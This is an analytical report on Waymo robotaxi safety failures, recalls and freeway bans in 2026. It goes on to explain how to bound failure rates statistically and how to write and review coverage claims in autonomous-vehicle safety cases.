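On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. This happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the vehicle, but still drove in. An out-of-distribution monitor would have added little, because the system had already detected the danger.

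Waymo responded by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, it changed its maps and kept vehicles away from times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads while it developed a final remedy. Such restrictions depend on accurate forecasts. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its vehicles were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April restrictions were not enough.

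### Freeway construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later California had banned its driverless vehicles from the state's freeways.

| Date in 2026 | Vehicles | Place | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Phoenix | Passed ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | 5 | Phoenix | The same |
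| 18 May | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 5 November | 3 | Highway 101, near Burlingame | Entered a closed construction zone |
| 6 November | 1 | Interstate 280, San Francisco | Tried to pass police who were slowing traffic |

The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the dates of the last two come from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The events cluster in time. Thirteen vehicles entered construction zones in April and May, but on only three days.

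After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of planned closures. That addressed vehicles driving past closure signs. In May, vehicles entered construction zones from the neighbouring lane because the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. If two failures are the same kind only when one fix handles both, these were different kinds, although a newspaper could reasonably describe both as "drove into a construction zone".

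Waymo then changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when detection is uncertain. It resumed freeway service on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

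If no incidents occurred between late June and October, the fleet went about 14 weeks without one and then had eight in just over five weeks. That pattern would be very unlikely at a constant rate, even allowing for clusters. A new software release, more freeway driving or a change in road works could explain it. Waymo has published neither its freeway mileage nor the number of closures its vehicles handled correctly, so outsiders can't tell which.

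The 6 November incident involved a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody passes while others clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo vehicle briefly used the shoulder to try to get past.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the vehicles an "imminent hazard". The department noted that the incidents happened after Waymo's earlier corrective actions. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over closed lanes and one over police hand signals, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and the one over closed lanes had no finished remedy.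 None of the freeway incidents caused a collision.

### A police officer hidden from view

The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo vehicle to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with another vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

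The recall documents may give a fuller explanation, but the sequence resembles the Tempe crash, in which the software discarded its earlier observations of a pedestrian when her label changed. In this case, Waymo's software seems to have treated an order to stop as lasting only while the officer was visible. More images of officers would not have exposed this, but a test in which an officer signals and then disappears behind a lorry would have. Waymo finished installing its fix on 6 November.

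### How many clean encounters a fix needs

Suppose Waymo, or a regulator, wants to show that a corrected vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a hazard. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure at 95% confidence. If the vehicle fails once, it takes about 4,700. How long a fleet needs depends on how common the hazard is:

| Hazard met once every | Miles for 3,000 encounters | Time at 50.7 million miles a quarter |
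|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 3 million | 5 days |
| 10,000 miles | 30 million | 8 weeks |
| 100,000 miles | 300 million | 18 months |
| 10 million miles | 30 billion | 148 years |

Stopped school buses probably belong near the top of this table during term time, and police traffic breaks presumably lie further down. For anything in the last row, engineers will never be able to verify a fix from service miles, so they have to stage the encounter or seek it out. CBS News reports that Waymo will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo could send them to scheduled closures, which would give a rate for closures of that kind, as the regulator wants.

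Showing that a fix helped takes fewer encounters than showing that the failure is now rare. If the old version failed in 1 in 100 encounters, 300 encounters without a failure are enough to show that the new version is better. The school-bus citations allow a rough check of this sort. Waymo counted 12 citations in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025, or about 1.7 a week, and reports none since March 2026. If the period since then includes at least 20 school weeks, the upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 a week, which is less than a tenth of the earlier rate, on a larger fleet. This is decent evidence of improvement if police kept looking as closely and the vehicles kept driving near schools at the same hours. It does not show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 encounters, because nobody has published the number of buses the vehicles stopped for.

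The encounters must also come after the last relevant software change, since the school-bus fault appeared only when an update altered something else. A cluster of encounters counts as one, because seven vehicles that correctly avoid the same cones on the same night provide little more evidence than one vehicle.

### The case for judging the fleet by its crash rate

These calculations treat one hazard at a time, and there is a serious argument that this misses the main point. A crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles reflects every hazard the vehicles met, as often as they met it, whether or not anyone had listed it. Waymo argues that its vehicles' crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers' if the vehicles could not handle many of the difficult situations people face.

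Waymo compares its driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most:

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

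The counts include crashes in which the Waymo vehicle was not at fault. Waymo vehicles were in 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. The advantage varies by type of crash. Among crashes with airbag deployment, there were only 41% fewer rear-end crashes, and the reductions in head-on and secondary crashes were not statistically significant.

Waymo chose the method, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports go to NHTSA and Waymo publishes its mileage. The injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. That correction is uncertain, but it is far too small to explain the whole gap. The figures for serious injuries include no such correction.

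The serious-injury figures imply about three crashes, against 58 for human drivers. Even the 95% upper bound for a count of three, about 7.8, is far below 58. The same number gives a bound for every individual hazard, including those nobody has thought of. At worst, one hazard caused all the serious crashes, so the expected number from that hazard is at most 7.8. Dividing by the number of encounters gives the largest share of them that could end in serious injury:

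| Hazard met once every | Encounters in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound on share ending in serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 27,130 | 0.03% |
| 1 million miles | 271 | 2.9% |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 29% |
| 100 million miles | 2.7 | None (100%) |

The crash rate is strong evidence about common hazards, and using it doesn't require a list of hazards. For a hazard met once in 10 million miles, however, it is consistent with nearly three serious crashes in ten encounters. If investigators established that none of the three crashes involved that hazard, that upper bound would fall to about 11%. For the thousands of rarer kinds of hazard in a heavy-tailed system, the crash rate limits their combined harm but gives almost no information about any one of them.

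### The IIHS study

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, supports the general result. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study left out minor crashes that human drivers would seldom report. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic (2026) adds that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes.

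In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', probably because it had driven few miles there. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. That could be because Waymo drives more at night, since the share doesn't account for miles driven in the dark. The study's benchmark also includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers, so the study doesn't compare the vehicles with attentive drivers alone. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the federal system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

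### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million death-free miles, but a single death would raise the upper bound on its death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo instead cites a simulated reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The reconstruction is useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, with the usual limits of simulation.

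The comparisons also cover only surface streets. Waymo says it left out freeways because its mileage there was limited, and the IIHS data ended before the public freeway service began. Neither study therefore provides evidence about freeways, where the largest cluster of failures in 2026 happened.

Pooling data from different software releases can also hide a fault. The release that passed school buses ran for about nine weeks at roughly two million miles a week. Those 18 million miles are about 7% of the total, so even a noticeable rise in crashes during that time would hardly change the average.

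According to Infobae's paraphrase, Koopman has objected that combined safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. His complaint about what the dashboards omit is fair, but their injury figures are still the best available evidence that these vehicles have caused less harm than human drivers would have on the same streets. However, a collision rate leaves out dangerous acts that happened to harm nobody. Schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 illegal passes of their buses. If one such pass in 1,000 injured a child, an invented but plausible figure, the chance of any injury among the 25 would be about 2.5%.

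## Writing and reviewing a coverage claim

A developer has to argue in a coverage claim that testing covered school buses, wheelchair users or any other particular hazard, because a low collision rate does not show this. A reviewer must be able to check the claim. Several standards and a new United Nations regulation describe the argument that should support it, but leave the developer to set most of the numbers.

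### What the standards ask about unknown hazards

ISO 21448 is the main standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from an inadequate specification or from components that do not perform well enough. Uber's rule that discarded a pedestrian's tracking history would fall under the standard, because the software worked as its engineers had designed it.

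The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which for a pedestrian detector might contain these examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight, and the detector finds them | A pedestrian stands in front of a low sun, and the detector sometimes misses them |
| **Unknown** | Someone crosses in a costume that no tester thought of, and the detector finds them | Someone crosses with a vehicle or load that no tester thought of, and the detector misses them |

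Wheelchair users are hard to place in this table if the test set contains none, because testers know that such people exist but not whether the detector finds them. A cautious developer would treat them as a known hazardous case until tests show otherwise.

According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the industry standards body ASAM, the standard requires a developer to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. ISO's published contents list includes separate sections on the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, the recommendation to release the system, and monitoring once it is in use. The developer has to decide what "sufficiently unlikely" means and justify the choice.

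dSPACE, which sells testing tools, describes the usual procedure. Engineers use simulation to look for unknown unsafe scenarios. Once they have found one, it is a known scenario that they can fix and verify. This works well if there are a few hundred kinds of hazard, but it would barely reduce the risk in Koopman's system with 100,000 equally rare kinds.

Three other documents apply similar reasoning to machine learning or to the whole vehicle:

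- ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It includes requirements for training and test data and for the assurance argument.
- UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case for the whole system. It has long lists of topics that the safety case must address, but sets no pass mark for driving performance.
- AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers followed, asks for evidence that the data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and for a final test on data that the development team has not used.

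Under AMLAS, developers judge a dataset's completeness against data requirements they wrote themselves. If those requirements don't mention wheelchair users, a dataset without any can still meet them.

### The UN regulation and its status

The UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and it binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can adopt through their own laws.

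The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which was too early for the binding version. The EU already has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022).

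The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that US regulators "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into national rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, and the agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

The UN rules require a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, though Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Regulators audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and after launch the manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles and report safety problems. Monitoring therefore seems to be the main way to detect hazards that nobody could reasonably foresee,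 and it detects them only after a vehicle has met one.

In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on the rules under which assessors would judge coverage by four things together: the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario, and compliance with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports a footnote acknowledging that no single item is enough. All four could still look complete for the invented detector if the scenario type were listed only as "pedestrian crossing".

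GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal by the engineering society SAE to let assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. A Commission proposal covers tests of the fallback response, which is what the system does when it can't continue driving normally. The manufacturer would justify the number of scenarios it chose. The revised text no longer refers to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, but a reviewer can still ask for the calculation. The final guidance may differ from these proposals.

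Some requirements also lack a matching method of assessment, as the United Kingdom pointed out in a September 2026 document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned more broadly that where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. It also asked regulators to specify how they would measure equivalence to a competent human driver. Both objections are reasonable, and outsiders can check a claim much more easily when it states its numbers and method.

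### Six steps to a claim

1. Fix the ODD, the software release and the unit of exposure. The ODD needs geographic limits, road types, speeds, weather, light and the road users the vehicle will meet. For a perception claim, the unit is normally the encounter. The developer also has to define a miss, for example as failing to detect a person early enough for the vehicle to stop.
2. List the hazards and record the encounters with each. The list should draw on the ODD, the hazard analysis, past incidents and other companies' recalls. Hazards with no encounters stay on it.
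3. State the failures and an upper bound for each hazard, with the confidence level and the way testers found the encounters.
4. Estimate how often the vehicle will meet kinds of hazard that are absent from the tests.
5. Attach the supporting evidence, such as simulation, a monitor or fleet records, and state the limits of each. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering company, says a safety argument must explain why the evidence is complete enough to support the claims. A list of attachments does not do that.
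6. State the remaining risk, name the person or board that accepts it, and list the events that will reopen the claim.

In the second step, the developer has to decide how much a hazard's rarity should count. DGITM (2023), a directorate of the French transport ministry, distinguishes approaches that give every scenario a frequency and a severity from those that require the system to handle specific scenarios however likely they are. Frequencies are useful for deciding what to test first. But if the developer weights everything by frequency, a detector that misses every wheelchair user can still look acceptable. For identifiable groups of people, a minimum standard that ignores frequency seems fairer.

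The fourth step needs a bound as well as an estimate. In the invented detector's 30,000 test encounters, 12 kinds of pedestrian appeared only once, so about 1 in 2,500 future encounters should involve an unseen kind. Suppose reviewers also list every kind in the first 20,000 encounters and find that five of the last 10,000 involve kinds not on the list. Assuming independent encounters, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unseen kinds is about 10.5/10,000, or 1 in 950. This bound is for a list drawn from only the first 20,000 encounters, so it is slightly cautious for the full test set.

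### The same test results in two claims

The developer's first draft reads:

> The detector is 99.99% reliable for pedestrians.

The test results support a longer statement:

> This claim covers release 7 of the pedestrian detector on the city streets in its operational design domain. A miss is an encounter in which the detector did not find the person early enough for the vehicle to stop. Release 7 missed nobody in 30,000 held-out encounters from 1,000 randomly chosen drives. Allowing for correlation between encounters on the same drive, its average miss rate is below 1 in 4,100 at 95% confidence. That average does not apply to rare groups. In a search of other driving logs, release 7 missed 2 of 40 people pushing bicycles (upper bound 15%) and 5 of 200 pedestrians in front of a low sun (upper bound 5%). It missed none of 60 dummies lying on a test track (upper bound 5%, for staged encounters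 only). The tests included no wheelchair users, so this claim does not cover them. About 1 in 2,500 pedestrian encounters will involve a kind of pedestrian absent from the 30,000, and at 95% confidence the share is below 1 in 950. This claim also does not cover prediction, planning or braking.

The 99.99% in the first draft comes from the zero-failure bound of 1 in 10,000, but the draft presents it as a measured reliability and omits the confidence level. The draft also treats all 30,000 encounters as independent, and the second version drops that assumption, which loosens the bound to 1 in 4,100. A developer should estimate the correlation between encounters on the same drive from its own data.

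"Reliable" could mean that the detector found the person in one frame or in every frame, so the second version defines a miss. It names the release because a later one may behave differently. It also limits the claim to the streets the developer sampled, since the results provide little evidence about rural roads.

"Pedestrians" was the most misleading word in the first draft, because readers would reasonably take it to include wheelchair users. The second version reports rare groups separately and explains how testers found each set of encounters, since 40 people from a log search are not a random sample. The fifth point covers kinds of people that nobody listed. The sixth point keeps readers from treating good detection as evidence that the vehicle will stop.

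The longer claim will not persuade a reviewer to approve driverless service, because it openly lacks evidence about wheelchair users. The developer could stage 299 encounters in varied conditions, which would give an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate if the system missed nobody. The developer could instead show that a separate system, such as one that stops for any solid object, protects wheelchair users, but that system would need to be tested on them too.

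### Putting the remaining risk in numbers

"Residual risk is acceptable" is easy to sign and hard to check. The developer can convert the bounds into the number of encounters expected in a limited launch. In the first million miles, at five pedestrians per mile, the vehicles would meet about 5 million pedestrians:

| Group | Expected encounters | Misses if the rate is at its upper bound |
|---|---|---|
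| All pedestrians | 5 million | 1,200 |
| People pushing bicycles (1 in 10,000) | 500 | 75 |
| Wheelchair users (1 in 100,000) | 50 | 50 |
| Kinds absent from the test set | 2,000 | Unknown |

The true numbers are probably lower, and few misses would lead to a collision. But the board can use the table to decide whether to accept the possibility of 50 missed wheelchair users or postpone the launch until there is some evidence about them. The people who sign off will rarely be the ones at risk, which is one reason to have someone outside the company review the decision.

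### Defects a reviewer can look for

| Defect | How it appears in the document | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| An average offered for a rare group | One percentage for "pedestrians" or "vulnerable road users" | Encounters and misses for each group, including groups with none |
| Frames counted as encounters | Sample sizes in "images" or "detections", or more samples per mile than the streets could supply | The number of encounters and of separate drives |
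| A list of hazards treated as the whole set | "100% of scenarios covered", with no explanation of how the developer wrote the list | The share of driving that fits no item, and the number of kinds seen once |
| An unvalidated monitor | A benchmark score, but no false alarms per mile or test of the vehicle's response | Results by kind of hazard, including kinds first met after engineers froze the monitor |
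| An unvalidated simulator | Virtual miles, or pictures that look realistic | Matched real and simulated encounters for this release, with the number that disagree |
| A fix declared too early | "Resolved", followed by a date | Encounters and failures since the fix |

Simple division often reveals the second defect. If a document reports 1.8 million pedestrian samples from 6,000 miles, that is 300 samples per mile. On streets with five pedestrians per mile, each person must have contributed about 60 samples on average, so the evidence consists of at most 30,000 encounters.

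Reviewers should also check whether the numbers in a claim are consistent. Those in the longer claim above may not be. Release 7 missed 2.5% of the pedestrians in front of a low sun. If such scenes make up 2% of encounters, the random test set of 30,000 encounters should have included about 600 of them and about 15 misses, but it had no misses. Perhaps the random drives included very few low-sun scenes, or the log search found unusually difficult ones. The developer needs to find out which, because the first explanation would mean that the random test set does not represent the ODD.

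Developers rarely publish complete safety cases for commercial vehicles, so it is hard to say how common these defects are in the documents that companies and regulators use. Published material does contain examples:

- SMIRK's developers, who did publish a full argument, set their limits on missed pedestrians as shares of images, which do not show how many pedestrians the system would miss for a whole encounter.
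- NVIDIA advertises its simulator's virtual miles without reporting how closely the simulator matches real driving.
- Waymo announced when it had installed its school-bus fix, but not how many buses its vehicles had since stopped for correctly.

De Gelder and colleagues did better. They reported their 100% coverage score together with the share of driving that fitted none of their categories.

Waymo's main argument for coverage is its low crash rate. If someone cites that rate to claim that the vehicles can handle a particular rare hazard, they are using an average as evidence about a rare group of cases. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* keep adding scenarios, so they can give a reviewer a growing list but no estimate of what it omits.

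### Events that reopen the claim

A coverage claim describes one software release in one set of conditions, so the developer should decide before launch which events will make the claim outdated. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to review the claim.

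For the invented detector, people could check 10,000 randomly chosen pedestrian encounters each month, using the raw recordings. If the true miss rate were 1 in 4,100, they would expect 2.4 misses, and six or more would occur only about 4% of the time. Six misses would therefore be a reasonable threshold for raising an alarm. Even a detector only just within its bound would cause a false alarm about once every two years.

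Several other events should reopen the claim even if no count has crossed a threshold:

- The detector misses a wheelchair user, or anyone else for whom the claim gives no bound.
- Engineers change the detector, the sensors or any software that uses the detector's output.
- The service expands to a new city, season, road type or time of day.
- The vehicles meet new kinds of pedestrian more often than the claim predicted.
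- Another company's vehicle fails in a way that this one might.

Software updates are the hardest to manage because developers release them often. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a system for managing AI in vehicles that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would avoid reapproving a vehicle after each model update. Full approval of every update would probably be impractical, but Waymo's school-bus fault came with an update. At a minimum, a developer should rerun the tests for every listed hazard on the complete system before each release, including hazards the update was not meant to affect.

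Indicators based on near misses can give earlier warning than crashes. The European Commission tested two on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers still need to check the recordings, because if the vehicle calculates distance from its own detections, the indicator shows nothing unusual when the detector misses a person.

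According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed that a performance problem in service should count as an unreasonable risk only after analysis of its frequency and severity within the ODD. This avoids treating every minor fault as a safety defect. For a rare hazard, though, a developer may wait years for enough cases to estimate a frequency. One failure in the fleet's first three encounters with the hazard is already strong evidence against a claim that the system nearly always handles it.

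The operator needs the right information to notice any of these events. *Safety Monitoring Framework*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, recommends that the manufacturer set out the monitoring each vehicle needs in a manual, which the operator then uses to define its own duties. Consumer Reports wants reports to regulators to include the miles driven, any use of remote assistance, and whether the vehicle had left its ODD. The operator should also report how often its vehicles encountered each hazard on the developer's list, because miles alone do not show, for example, how often they met a stopped school bus.

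When a failure leads to a fix, the developer should restart the count for that hazard and mark the old result as belonging to an earlier release. The claim should then give only the looser bound that the new encounters support.
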